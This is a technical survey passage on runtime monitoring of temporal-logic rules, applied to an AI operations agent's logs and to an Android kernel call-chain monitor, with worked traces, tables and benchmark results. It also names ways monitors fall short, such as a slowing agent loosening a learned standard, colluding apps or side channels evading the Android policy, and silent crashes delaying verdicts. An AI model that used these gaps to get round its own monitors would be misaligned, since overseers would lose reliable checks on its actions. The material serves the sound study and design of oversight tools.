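People want to know whether R3 holds, so researchers have looked for methods that give a more informative verdict than a permanent "inconclusive". Three short runs show how these methods differ. The first two are from *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), with tickets in place of the paper's requests and grants.

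- Run A: open, other, close, open, other, other, other
- Run B: open, other, close, open, other, close, open
- Run C: open, other, close, open, other, close

In run A, the second ticket has been open for longer than the first one took to close. In run B, the agent has closed each of the first two tickets after two steps and has just opened a third. Run C is run B without its last event.

| Method | Run A | Run B | Run C |
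|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued LTL₃ | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Finite-trace LTL | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Four-valued LTL | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true |
| Counting semantics | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true |
| Robust LTL | ???1 | ???1 | ???1 |
| Partial monitor | give up | give up | give up |
| Deadline of three steps | violated | inconclusive | inconclusive |

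### Judging the run as if it ended now

Finite-trace LTL evaluates a formula on the recorded events and ignores possible continuations. G φ means that φ holds at every remaining event, and F φ means that it holds at at least one of them. Because the last event has no successor, there are two "next" operators, strong next, which is false at the last event, and weak next, which is true there. R3 holds on a finite trace exactly when no opening comes after the last closing, so a two-state machine can check it.

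| Current state | open | close | other | Verdict if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Pending | Clear | Clear | satisfied |
| Pending | Pending | Clear | Pending | violated |

This gives a definite answer once a run is over, and agents' tasks usually end. If the log records the end of the task as an event, the same condition becomes a safety rule, "never finish with a ticket open", which a gate can enforce by blocking the agent from finishing.

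The verdict is not final while the agent is still working, and it depends on when the observer stops recording. Bartocci and colleagues describe a system that receives two kinds of request alternately and grants each one a step later. A request is always waiting, so finite-trace LTL reports a violation wherever the recording stops, even though the system grants every request. The same would happen to a help-desk agent that answers every request but is busy enough to always have one open.

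Four-valued LTL, another proposal by Bauer and colleagues, distinguishes provisional verdicts from final ones. It reports "true" or "false" when LTL₃ has a final verdict, and otherwise reports the finite-trace verdict as "presumably true" or "presumably false". R2 is false once the agent makes an unapproved deletion, whereas R3 is only presumably false while a ticket is open. Provisional verdicts can change any number of times, and for R3 they change whenever the agent opens a ticket with none pending or closes all pending tickets. "Presumably" also suggests more evidence than there is, because the provisional verdict depends only on whether an obligation is outstanding at the last event. Runs A and B therefore get the same verdict.

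### Predicting from past waiting times

Bartocci and colleagues designed their counting semantics to distinguish runs A and B. For each position in the trace, it computes a pair (s, f), where s is the smallest number of further steps after which the formula could be shown to be satisfied, and f is the corresponding number for a violation. Either value can also be ∞, which means that only an infinite continuation could establish that outcome, or a dash, which means that the outcome is impossible.

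At the first event of run B, the formula F close has the pair (2, –), because a closing comes two steps later and nothing can undo it. At the seventh event, where the third ticket opens, the pair is (1, ∞). The earliest possible closing is one step away, just after the end of the record, and only an endless wait would violate the formula. The longest successful wait so far is 2 steps, and 1 is within that range, so the method gives the verdict "presumably true". In run A, the second ticket opened at the fourth event and could close at the eighth at the earliest, so s = 4. No earlier ticket took more than 2 steps, so the verdict is "presumably false".

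The prediction can be wrong, and later events can reverse it. In run A, the verdict turns negative at the sixth event, when the shortest possible wait reaches 3. If a closing had arrived at the seventh, the verdict would have returned to "presumably true", and a wait of 3 would have counted as normal from then on. An agent that slows down gradually therefore increases the wait that the method accepts as normal. The monitor also has to store waiting times, which have no upper limit, so a fixed set of states isn't enough.

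Bartocci and colleagues tried the method on ten pairs of a formula and a trace. LTL₃ was inconclusive on all ten, while the counting semantics gave five verdicts of "presumably true" and five of "presumably false". They constructed the pairs by hand to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so the results show how the definitions behave but don't measure how often the predictions are correct.

Three of the ten pairs reveal a weakness. They use the same trace and three formulas that mean the same thing, namely that r or g occurs infinitely often:

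| Formula | Verdict on the same trace |
|---|---|
| G(F r ∨ F g) | presumably false |
| G F(r ∨ g) | presumably false |
| G F r ∨ G F g | presumably true |

In this trace g occurs at every second step, so the first two verdicts are hard to defend. The method predicts each part of a formula separately and then combines the predictions, and in the first formula the poor prediction for r overrides the good one for g. Evaluating the parts separately is fast, but it can miss a violation that is already certain, such as the one in the outbox rule.

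### Grading violations with robust LTL

Robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, distinguishes small violations from large ones. It gives a formula a value of four bits instead of true or false. For G p, the bits answer four questions of decreasing strictness:

1. Does p hold at every event?
2. Does p hold at every event from some point on?
3. Does p hold infinitely often?
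4. Does p hold at least once?

A "yes" to one question implies a "yes" to those below it, so only five values are possible, from 0000 to 1111. Mascle and colleagues turn this into a monitor by applying the LTL₃ idea to each bit separately. A bit is 1 if every continuation makes it 1, 0 if every continuation makes it 0, and ? otherwise. Their example is a drone that should always fly stably. After a shaky take-off, an ordinary monitor reports a violation and gives no further information. The robust monitor reports 0???, then 0??1 once the drone has been stable for a moment.

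They built monitors for the 97 formulas of Dwyer's collection and compared them with the output of LTL3 Tools:

| | LTL₃ | Robust LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorable formulas | 54 of 97 | 97 of 97 |
| Largest monitor | 6 states | 8 states |
| Typical construction time, 54 formulas monitorable under both | about 0.1 s | about 2.6 s |

On those 54 formulas, the robust monitors were on average about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary ones. The slowest robust monitor to construct, for a response rule, took 551 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the ordinary one. In 76 of the 97 cases, the robust monitor had more distinct verdicts than the ordinary one.

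The rise from 54 to 97 depends on a weaker test. Mascle and colleagues count a rule as monitorable in robust LTL if no prefix leaves the monitor at ???? for ever, so a single settled bit is enough. For R3, the fourth bit is 1 if at least one event in the trace either is not an opening or is followed by a closing. The robust monitor for R3 therefore reports ???? until the first event that is not an opening and ???1 for ever after, whatever happens to the tickets. The experiment's full results fit this pattern. Each of the 43 formulas that LTL₃ could not monitor went from one possible verdict to just two, and for 36 of them the robust monitor has only two states.

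Settled bits are final, so unlike predictions, they can't turn out wrong. But the bit settled for R3 belongs to a much weaker statement than R3. Robust LTL is more useful for safety rules, where it can show whether the agent's behaviour improved after a violation.

### Assumptions about the system

LTL₃ also considers continuations that the system could never produce. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) point out in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that knowledge about the system can therefore make an unmonitorable rule monitorable, or the reverse. Suppose the agent can shut down at any time, and nobody opens or closes tickets after that. Every prefix can then be extended with a shutdown, which settles R3. The rule is violated if a ticket is open at that point and satisfied otherwise, so the finite-trace verdict at the end of the run is final.

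The verdict is then only as reliable as the assumption. If a colleague closes the ticket an hour after the agent shuts down, the monitor will have reported a violation that didn't happen.

Some researchers have also proposed monitors that analyse a program's code to predict the next few events exactly. This can give an earlier verdict on a safety rule, but it doesn't help with R3, which is undecided after every finite prefix, including one extended by the predicted events.

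### Monitors that give up

Ferrando and Cardoso keep the three verdicts and add a fourth, "give up", for ugly prefixes. Their program takes a compiled monitor and checks, for each inconclusive state, whether any path leads to a final verdict. If none does, it relabels the state "give up". R3's monitor has only one state, which the program relabels, so the monitor returns "give up" before the first event.

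The method is more useful for rules that are undecidable only on some runs. Ferrando and Cardoso's example is a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. While radiation is low, the monitor waits. If the rover measures high radiation, it must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and the monitor can confirm when it does. If it measures medium radiation, it must keep returning to the tanks forever. No finite record can confirm or refute that, so the monitor gives up, and the operator can switch it off to free memory.

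Partial monitoring leaves the meanings of "satisfied" and "violated" unchanged, and "give up" is equally final. However, "give up" only shows that the monitor can no longer decide the formula, and provides no information about the tickets. It also applies to the formula as a whole. A monitor for R2 ∧ R3 never gives up, because an unapproved deletion always remains possible, so its output doesn't reveal that it cannot decide the rule about tickets. Compiling the two rules separately would reveal this immediately.

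### Replacing R3 with a deadline

Adding a deadline of three steps turns R3 into the safety rule G(open → F[≤ 3 steps] close), whose monitor reports a final violation at the seventh event of run A. The new rule is stricter than R3 because closing a ticket late also violates it. Its monitor never reports "satisfied", because a later ticket could still miss the deadline.

No choice of deadline makes the two rules equivalent. An agent that closes its first ticket after one step, its second after two, its third after three and so on obeys R3 but eventually misses any fixed deadline. Even an infinite list of monitorable rules joined by "or" can't replace R3. Diekert and colleagues cite this result for the rule "infinitely many a's", and it also holds for R3 because R3 requires infinitely many moments at which no ticket is open.

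This difference rarely matters in practice, because an organisation that wants its tickets closed wants them closed within a reasonable time. The rule's author has to choose a limit, and can reasonably base it on past waiting times. A limit fixed in advance doesn't loosen when the agent slows down, unlike the standard in the counting semantics.

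## The Android kernel monitor and rules about the recent past

R1, R2, R4 and R5 can all take the form "at every event, some condition on the past holds". A monitor can check such a rule without considering how the run might continue, because the condition refers only to what has already happened. Roşu proves in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that the safety rules are exactly the rules of this form, if any condition on the past is allowed. Past-time LTL expresses only some of these conditions, but its monitors are small and easy to build.

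Gunadi and Tiu (2013), in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, put monitors of this kind into the Android kernel. Android can generate thousands of events an hour, so a monitor that stored them all would keep getting slower. They therefore required their monitor to be trace-length independent, meaning that its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace.

### Chains of calls between apps

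Android gives each app its own user ID and a sandbox to run in. An app must request permission at installation to send text messages, and Android checks the permission each time the app uses the service. But apps can call each other. Suppose a game has no permission to send texts, but a messaging app does, and it exposes a function that sends a text for any caller. The game can call that function, and Android allows the text because the messaging app has permission. This is a confused deputy attack. As with the operations agent, each call is allowed on its own, and the harm comes from the sequence.

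The monitor reads events of the form call(x, y), meaning that app x calls y, each with a timestamp in milliseconds. Here y is another app or a protected service such as text messaging. To find out whether the messaging app acted on the game's behalf, one would normally have to analyse its code. Gunadi and Tiu use timing instead. If A calls B and B calls C shortly afterwards, they treat the two calls as one chain:

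trans(x, y) := call(x, y) ∨ ∃z (earlier[< n] trans(x, z) ∧ call(z, y))

The operator "earlier[< n]" requires its formula to have held at a preceding event less than n time units ago. So x reaches y if x calls y directly, or if x recently reached some app z that now calls y. One of their policies uses this definition to describe a forbidden pattern:

∃x (trans(x, sms) ∧ ¬system(x) ∧ ¬hasPermission(x))

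The rule forbids an app from reaching the text service through a chain of calls unless the app is part of the system or has permission to send texts. The monitor terminates any call that would make the formula true.

Let n be ten seconds. The game calls the messaging app at second 0, which makes trans(game, messaging) true. At second 3 the messaging app calls the text service, so trans(game, sms) becomes true and the monitor terminates the call. If the messaging app had waited ten seconds, the monitor would have allowed the call. The limit applies to each link separately, so a long chain can take much longer than ten seconds in total.

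The timing rule can block harmless actions and miss attacks. If the user sends a text three seconds after an unrelated call from the game, the monitor blocks the text. Gunadi and Tiu concede that two malicious apps can evade the rule by cooperating, so they address only attacks that exploit an innocent app.

### One step back is enough

Their algorithm extends one that Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, published in 2002 for testing software at NASA. It relies on the fact that the value of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on values from the event before:

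- previously φ, now = φ, before
- once φ, now = (φ, now) ∨ (once φ, before)
- φ since ψ, now = (ψ, now) ∨ ((φ, now) ∧ (φ since ψ, before))

The monitor keeps two rows of bits, one for the current event and one for the previous event. Each row has one bit per subformula. When an event arrives, the monitor fills in the current row, starting with the propositions and working up to the whole formula. If the bit for the whole formula is 0, it reports a violation. It then copies the current row over the previous one.

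In its past-time form, R1 is G(delete → once approve). The monitor loops over the events and evaluates only the part in brackets at each one, because the loop implements the G. Before the first event, "once approve" is 0.

| Step | Event | approve | delete | once approve | delete → once approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | other | 0 | 0 | 0 ∨ 0 = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | delete | 0 | 1 | 0 ∨ 0 = 0 | 0, violation |
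| 3 | approve | 1 | 0 | 1 ∨ 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | delete | 0 | 1 | 0 ∨ 1 = 1 | 1 |

At step 4 the condition holds again, although R1 has been violated since step 2. To report the final verdict on R1, the monitor needs one more bit to record the violation. A gate would block the deletion at step 2 and keep the previous row unchanged.

The monitor doesn't need to keep most of these bits until the next event. It recomputes *approve* and *delete* each time and keeps only "once approve". In Havelund and Roşu's own example, the monitor keeps three of nine bits. Roşu later gave a general version of the algorithm that stores one bit per temporal operator.

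For R2, the bit for "¬delete since approve" is 0 exactly when the hand-drawn machine is in *Locked* and 1 when it is in *Unlocked*. When a deletion arrives, the monitor checks the old value of the bit and then sets it to 0. R2's "previously" operator refers to the same old value, so one bit is enough for both operators.

Implementations differ in how they evaluate "previously" at the first event, which has no predecessor. Havelund and Roşu treat the first state as if it had always held, because a monitor may attach to a program that is already running. Under this convention, "previously approve" is true at the first event if that event is an approval. Gunadi and Tiu make "previously" false at the first event.

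This simple method can detect a violation later than an LTL₃ monitor would. If an author writes a ban on deletions as G ¬previously delete, the bits show the violation only at the event after the deletion, which is too late for a gate to block the deletion. The past-time forms of R1, R2, R4 and R5 avoid this problem because each becomes false at the forbidden deletion.

### Bits and states

Like the flip-flops in Finkbeiner and Kuhtz's circuits, k bits can represent up to 2^k states. For R1 and R2, the bits and the explicit table are about equally small, but their sizes differ greatly for a rule that requires an approval exactly n events before each deletion.

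The monitor for this rule needs n bits to record whether each of the last n events was an approval. An explicit machine needs 2^n states besides the violation state, or 1,024 for n = 10. No two of these states can be merged. For example, with n = 10, two histories might differ only in whether the third-last event was an approval. If the agent then does seven other things and deletes something, that event is exactly ten events before the deletion, and the rule allows the deletion only if the event was an approval.

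Roşu uses a similar argument to show that one bit per operator is the best possible in general. His formula has k parts, each of which allows a certain event only if a certain past-time condition holds. If the conditions are unrelated, the monitor must always track whether each one holds, because any of the k events could come next. It therefore has to distinguish 2^k situations, which takes k bits.

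Writing a rule in past-time form thus avoids the double-exponential growth that compiling future-time LTL can cause. The explicit table can still be exponential in the number of operators, but it doesn't have to be built. Without it, the monitor uses less memory but must evaluate a few logical operations per event instead of looking up one entry.

Some notations for safety rules can require much more memory. Roşu proves that for regular expressions that allow "not", no fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the expression bounds the memory needed in every case.

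### Why R4 needs only one timestamp

R4 allows a deletion only within 10 minutes of an approval. The monitor needs to store only the time of the latest approval, because if that one is too old, so are all the earlier ones.

The Android monitor stores an age instead of a time. For each metric operator it keeps a number m, the length of the shortest window for which the formula would still be true. For "once[< n] approve", the update works as follows, where Δ is the time since the previous event:

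- if the current event is an approval, the formula is true and m becomes 1;
- otherwise, if the formula was true before and m + Δ ≤ n, it stays true and m increases by Δ;
- otherwise, it is false and m becomes 0.

The metric form of "since" works the same way, except that its first argument must also hold at the current event for the formula to stay true. With timestamps in whole minutes, "at most 10 minutes ago" means "less than 11 minutes ago", so n is 11 for R4.

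| Time | Event | Δ | m + Δ | Recent approval? | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | approve | – | – | yes | 1 |
| 9:04 | approve | 4 | – | yes | 1 |
| 9:12 | delete | 8 | 9 | yes | 9 |
| 9:15 | delete | 3 | 12 | no, violation | 0 |

Timestamps can in principle grow without limit, but Android stores them in fixed-size fields, so the memory for a given policy is constant. The paper's pseudocode for the "since" operator without a time limit contains a mistake. It uses the previous value of ψ instead of the previous value of "φ since ψ", so a monitor implemented this way would lose an approval after two events.

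Gunadi and Tiu allow only windows of the form [0, n), which reach from the present back to a fixed limit. If a window starts further back, the monitor may need more than one timestamp. Suppose a company enforces a cooling-off period by allowing deletions only between 5 and 10 minutes after an approval. With approvals at 9:00 and 9:04, a deletion at 9:06 depends on the first approval, because the second is only 2 minutes old. A deletion at 9:12 depends on the second, because the first is now 12 minutes old. The monitor therefore has to store both times, and more if approvals arrive more often.

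Some earlier algorithms handled general windows by creating a separate formula for every possible subinterval. Gunadi and Tiu calculate the number of formulas needed for a rule about three successive calls, with up to 10 seconds between each call and the next. The rule has two nested windows of 10,000 milliseconds, which lead to about 2.5 × 10^15 formulas. Their memory estimate of "more than 30 GB" is far too low, because even one bit per formula comes to over 300 terabytes. Other algorithms keep a list of timestamps for each operator. This takes much less memory, but the list has no fixed maximum length, because any number of events can fall within the window.

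### Recursive rules and quantifiers over apps

The definition of trans refers to itself, so a monitor could loop forever while evaluating it. Gunadi and Tiu prevent this by requiring every recursive use to appear under an operator that refers to an earlier event, which in trans is "earlier[< n]". The value of trans at the current event then depends only on the current calls and on stored values, so the monitor can give trans(game, sms) its own bit, like any other subformula.

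They assume a finite set of apps that does not change, and replace the quantifier "there is an app x" with a long "or" that has one part for each app. This is simple, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 apps and services, trans has 2,500 pairs (x, y), and the monitor has to check 50 possible intermediaries z for each pair, which makes 125,000 combinations.

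The same method would work for R5 if the agent could delete only objects on a short list known in advance. It fails when the agent creates new files and records as it runs, and general first-order rules need other algorithms. Gunadi and Tiu point out that no trace-length independent method can cover all of first-order LTL.

### Overhead on a phone

Gunadi and Tiu implemented the monitor in Android 4.1 and tested it in an emulator and on a Samsung Galaxy Nexus phone. A generator translates a policy into C code, which they compile into a kernel module and add to the phone's boot image. Hooks in Android's application framework report calls between apps, and the module allows or blocks each call to a protected service. The hooks cover internet access, text messages, location and contacts.

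To measure the overhead, they built a chain of ten apps that call one another and timed it from end to end, both with the apps suspended in the background cache and with them not in the cache.

| Forbidden pattern | Not cached (ms) | Cached (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 758 | 169 |
| Direct call by an untrusted app | 766.4 | 143.6 |
| Chain started by an app without permission | 936.5 | 423.6 |
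| Chain started by an untrusted app | 946.8 | 418.3 |
| Chain to the internet by an untrusted app that has read the contacts | 924.3 | 427.5 |

The rule about direct calls added almost no delay. When the apps were cached, the phone was faster with this rule than without a monitor, so differences of 25 milliseconds are probably noise. The rules about chains made the calls take 22–25% longer when the apps were not cached, and about two and a half times as long when they were.

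The monitor spent about 1 millisecond on each event under the simple rule and about 10 under the others. Ten calls at 10 milliseconds each would account for only 100 of the roughly 250 milliseconds added in the cached case. Gunadi and Tiu attribute more of the overhead to the memory needed to process an event, which rises sharply when a rule has three variables instead of two. Listing the apps therefore adds more overhead than keeping track of past events. The time per call stayed roughly constant as the history grew, as it should for a trace-length independent monitor.

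These tests used apps written for the purpose, so they show that the monitor works and how much it slows the phone, but not how many real attacks it would catch or how often it would block harmless calls. The monitor also checks only calls that go through Android's standard message system, so apps can evade it by communicating through files or by changing the phone's vibration setting. Gunadi and Tiu describe the implementation as a proof of concept. The later Android monitors in *RV-Android* (Daian, Falcone and colleagues, 2015) run outside the kernel and need no changes to the operating system.

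### Rules that count

Malware often makes phones send bulk text messages, and a rule against this has to count the messages. In *Trace-Length Independent Runtime Monitoring of Quantitative Policies in LTL*, Du, Liu and Tiu therefore add a counting operator to past-time LTL and implement it in the same Android framework. The operator counts how many times one condition has held since another last held. One of their example rules locks an account after three wrong passwords with no correct one in between.

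For the operations agent, a similar rule could allow at most five deletions since the last approval. The monitor needs only the values 0 to 6, because any count above five has the same consequence. Du and colleagues prove that a condition on a single count is trace-length independent exactly when its truth value eventually repeats in a fixed cycle as the count rises. This covers every fixed limit and conditions such as "the count is even".

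A version of R2 that let approvals accumulate would require comparing the number of deletions with the number of approvals, which no finite-state machine can do without a cap. But a 64-bit counter would never overflow in practice, so the rule is still easy to monitor.

### Marking the future instead of storing the past

The cooling-off rule needs a window that starts in the past, which the Android monitor does not offer. Ulus (2026) handles such windows in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*. When an approval arrives, the monitor in that paper marks all the future times at which the approval will count. When a deletion comes later, it only has to check whether the current time is marked.

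A sequential network is a set of small computing nodes, one for each subformula, that update in a fixed order at each step. For operators without time limits, each node stores one bit and uses the same recurrences as Havelund and Roşu's algorithm. A node for an operator with a window from a to b stores a set of future times. If φ since[a, b] ψ is the formula and k is the current time, the node does the following:

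1. If φ is false now, it erases all marks.
2. If ψ is true now, it marks every time from k + a to k + b.
3. It outputs "true" if k is marked, and discards marks that lie in the past.

Let the cooling-off rule also allow the manager to revoke all approvals. A deletion then requires ¬revoke since[5, 10] approve, with times in minutes.

| Minute | Event | Marked minutes afterwards | Deletion allowed now? |
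|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve | 5–10 | no |
| 4 | approve | 5–14 | no |
| 6 | delete | 6–14 | yes |
| 7 | revoke | none | no |
| 12 | delete | none | no |

At minute 4, the new marks for minutes 9–14 overlap with the old ones for 5–10, so the node can store them as one interval with two endpoints. This merging keeps memory use small even when approvals are frequent. Windows of the form [0, n) need very little memory because every approval marks an interval that begins immediately. The marks therefore always merge into one interval starting at the present, and the monitor needs to store only where it ends.

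Merging doesn't help when the window is narrow and far in the past. If a deletion requires an approval exactly 600 steps ago, and approvals arrive every second step, the marks never touch and the node has to store about 300 of them. This is the timed version of the rule that needed n bits.

Ulus compared Reelay, a C++ library that implements these networks, with the monitors MonPoly and Aerial on a 3.8 GHz Intel Xeon processor. MonPoly stores the relevant events in the window, while Aerial breaks the window into single steps. The times below are for traces of one million steps.

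| Window | Reelay | MonPoly | Aerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 600 steps ago | 0.26 s | 2.9 s | 315.6 s |
| 1 to 600 steps ago, frequent events | 0.37 s | 36.8 s | 401.8 s |
| Exactly 6 steps ago | 0.39 s | 3.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Exactly 600 steps ago, frequent events | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 294.0 s |

Reelay was fastest throughout, but its time grew 27-fold between the last two rows. On 30 other benchmarks modelled on common kinds of rules, it took 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, while MonPoly took 4.8 to 9.6. As Ulus notes, part of the gap comes from the programming languages, since MonPoly and Aerial are written in OCaml. Any of these speeds would do for an agent that makes one tool call every few seconds, because even Aerial's slowest result in the table is about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

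How the monitor represents time matters more for an agent. These tests used discrete time, with one update per clock tick, but an agent's log may have millisecond timestamps with long gaps between calls. Reelay can also treat time as continuous and process a stretch in which nothing changes as a single step. When Ulus gave the continuous version the same tick-by-tick input, it took three to five times as long as the discrete one. But in one benchmark, merging the unchanged stretches reduced a million ticks to about 4,000 segments, and the continuous version then took 0.023 seconds, compared with 0.217 for the discrete version.

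## Response deadlines and monitors with clocks

Suppose the operations agent also watches a server, and its company has the rule "every alert is acknowledged within 300 seconds". This is R3 with a deadline, counted in seconds instead of steps. A monitor for R4 can check a deletion as soon as it arrives, because the approval must have come in the last 10 minutes, but a monitor for this new rule has to wait after an alert to check whether an acknowledgement follows in time.

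In *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart extended their three-valued construction to rules of this kind. They write the rules in timed LTL (TLTL), which adds clocks to LTL.

### Event clocks

TLTL describes timed traces, in which every event has a timestamp. Each kind of event has two clocks. The recording clock for *ack* gives the time since the last acknowledgement, and the predicting clock gives the time until the next one. A clock is undefined if there is no such event. The formula ◁ack ∈ I means that the recording clock lies in the interval I, and ▷ack ∈ I means the same for the predicting clock. The deadline rule is then

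G(alert → ▷ack ∈ [0, 300])

Recording clocks cover past limits such as the one in R4. Some monitors for AI agents use clocks that count steps instead of seconds.

A predicting clock refers only to the next event of its kind. This does not affect the deadline rule, because if any acknowledgement arrives within 300 seconds, the next one does too. It does matter when the window starts later, for example when a check must come between 60 and 300 seconds after an alert. If one check comes after 10 seconds and another after 100, ▷check ∈ [60, 300] is false, even though the second check is on time.

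### Three alerts and two acknowledgements

The monitor can compute a recording clock from events it has already read, but the value of a predicting clock depends on events that haven't happened. Bauer and colleagues therefore treat predicting clocks symbolically. Instead of a number, the monitor stores the interval of values that the clock may still have if the run is to obey the rule. For the deadline rule it does the following:

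- When an alert arrives, it intersects the stored interval with [0, 300].
- When time passes, it moves both ends of the interval down by the same amount, but the lower end stops at 0. If the upper end falls below 0, no value is left and the run has broken the rule.
- When an acknowledgement arrives, it checks that the interval contains 0 and then removes the interval.

Take three alerts, at 0, 120 and 400 seconds, and two acknowledgements, at 250 and 760 seconds.

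| Time (s) | Event | Interval just before | Interval afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | alert | none | [0, 300] | inconclusive |
| 120 | alert | [0, 180] | [0, 180] | inconclusive |
| 250 | ack | [0, 50] | none | inconclusive |
| 400 | alert | none | [0, 300] | inconclusive |
| 760 | ack | empty | – | violated |

At 120 seconds, 300 seconds remain to respond to the new alert but only 180 to respond to the old one, and the intersection of the two constraints is the stricter limit. The monitor therefore needs to store only the time of the oldest open alert, whereas a monitor for R4 needs to store only the time of the latest approval.

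As with the tickets in R3, one acknowledgement answers every open alert. If each acknowledgement had to name its alert, the monitor would need a separate interval for every open alert.

### Building and running the timed monitor

As for LTL, the construction starts with one automaton for the rule and one for its negation. Both are event-clock automata, whose transitions can carry conditions on the clocks. The automaton for the deadline rule needs only one state, which loops on every event. The loop for *alert* requires the predicting clock for *ack* to be at most 300. The automaton for the negation needs two states. At any alert, it can move to the second state on the condition that the next acknowledgement will come late or never, and that state accepts whatever follows.

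For LTL, the algorithm tests each state once to see whether the automaton can still accept some continuation. That test is not enough here, because the answer also depends on the clocks. Bauer and colleagues show this with a small automaton that reads an *a*, then a *b* at least two time units later, and then only further *a*'s, each at most one unit after the previous *a*. When the automaton reaches its last state, at least two units have already passed since the last *a*, so the next one must come too late. Testing the state without the clocks would miss this, because the state itself allows *a*'s to follow each other quickly forever.

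They therefore divide the possible clock values into finitely many regions. Two sets of values belong to the same region if, up to the largest constant in the rule, they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks show a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. Clock values in the same region allow the same sequences of future events, though perhaps with slightly different timing, so the algorithm can test each combination of state and region before the run starts and store the answers in a table.

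During the run, the monitor keeps a set of pairs for each automaton, each with a state and its clock information. After each event, it computes the possible successors and uses the table to drop those with no accepting continuation. The verdict is *violated* if no pairs are left for the rule and *satisfied* if none are left for its negation. The monitor does this work as events arrive because the subset construction, which turned the untimed automata into one lookup table, doesn't extend straightforwardly to timed automata.

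The number of regions can grow exponentially with both the length of the formula and its largest constant, so the choice of time unit matters. A deadline of 300 seconds has the constant 300 in seconds, 300,000 in milliseconds, and 1 if the unit is five minutes. The larger unit loses no precision because timestamps can be fractions, but adding a seven-second deadline would require a unit of one second. Bauer and colleagues also note that coarser divisions than regions can work.

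The 2006 paper stated that an automaton accepts an infinite timed trace exactly when it has an accepting symbolic run on it. In a longer report from 2007, Bauer and colleagues corrected this, because some symbolic runs match no real run. For instance, a symbolic run can require an acknowledgement at some unspecified later time, and the interval of allowed times, [0, ∞), never becomes empty, even if the acknowledgement never arrives. The correction does not affect the monitor, which checks only whether some symbolic run on a finite prefix ends in a pair from which the automaton can still accept. Bauer and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the prefix has an accepted continuation.

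Their report includes the deadline rule with a limit of five time units. As with the three-step deadline for tickets, the verdict is never *satisfied*.

### Detecting a missed deadline by silence

In the example, the deadline for the third alert passed at 700 seconds, but the monitor did not report the violation until 760 seconds. It checked the clock only when an event arrived, and none arrived in between. Any event after 700 seconds would have revealed the violation, even one unrelated to alerts. If the agent had crashed and logged nothing more, the monitor would have stayed at *inconclusive* forever.

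The remedy in the 2006 paper is a timer. After each event, the monitor computes the time by which something must happen for the rule to remain satisfiable and sets an alarm for that time. Here the alarm goes off just after 700 seconds, and the monitor reports the violation without reading a new event. The alarm is reliable only if the log is up to date. If events can reach the monitor five seconds late, an acknowledgement from second 698 may still be on its way, so the alarm should be set for 705 instead.

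*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines a monitor's verdict using both the events so far and the current time, which may be later than the last event. A period without events can therefore satisfy a rule as well as violate it. One example in the paper requires an *a* in the first 10 seconds and no *b* in the first 20. If an *a* occurs at second 3 and a *c* at second 7, the verdict is inconclusive at second 7 and satisfied at second 22, even with no events in between. The same definition helps with stored logs. If a log ends with the alert at 400 seconds, the events alone leave the rule undecided, but a note that recording stopped at 900 seconds shows a violation.

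Grosen and colleagues also replace the verdict *inconclusive* with the least time before the rule could be satisfied and the least time before it could be violated. Just after the alert at 120 seconds, these are infinity and 180 seconds. A simpler calculation gives how long the monitor can wait before waking up, which is the time until the verdict changes if no further event arrives. The wait lasts until the deadline if an alert is open. Otherwise it is infinite, and the monitor needs no timer.

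A missed deadline is guaranteed to become detectable eventually only because time keeps advancing. An infinite trace with events at ½, ¾, ⅞ seconds and so on would never reach second 1, let alone second 300. The definitions exclude such traces by requiring timestamps to grow without bound, as they do in any real system.

### When one timestamp is not enough

Now let the rule say that each alert is followed by a check exactly 300 seconds later. In metric temporal logic (MTL), which puts time limits on the operators of LTL, this is

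G(alert → F[= 300 s] check)

Storing only the time of the oldest open alert is no longer enough, because the monitor must check each alert at its own time. At 100 alerts a second, it may have to store 30,000 timestamps. It can't merge or drop any of them, for the same reason that the rule about an approval exactly n events earlier needed n bits.

A less exact rule can have the same problem. Suppose the check may come between 60 and 300 seconds after the alert. A check then answers every open alert that is at least 60 seconds old and leaves the newer ones open. Any alert from the last minute could become the oldest open one, depending on when the next check comes. The monitor has to store all of them, up to 6,000 at the same rate, plus the oldest open alert from before that minute. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) state in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that response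 rules with a deadline need unbounded memory in general, but that bounded memory is enough when the window starts at 0.

TLTL avoids the problem by expressing less. The formula G(alert → ▷check ∈ [300, 300]) differs from the exact rule because it requires the *next* check after each alert to come exactly 300 seconds later. If alerts arrive at 0 and 10 seconds with no check in between, the next check would have to come at both 300 and 310 seconds. No time satisfies both, so the monitor reports a violation as soon as the second alert arrives. The monitor needs very little memory.

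### Bounded variability

When timestamps can be any real numbers, any number of alerts can fit into 300 seconds, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to check the exact rule. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, therefore assume bounded variability, which means that at most k events of any kind, not just alerts, occur in any open interval one time unit long. The value of k must be known in advance. An agent stuck in a fast loop could break this assumption.

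Under this assumption, they obtain a trace-length independent monitor for formulas that consist of an ordinary LTL formula, the backbone, whose propositions stand for metric formulas with bounded windows. Finkbeiner and Kuhtz divided their formulas for circuits in a similar way. The exact rule already has the required form, with backbone G q, where q stands for "alert → F[= 300 s] check".

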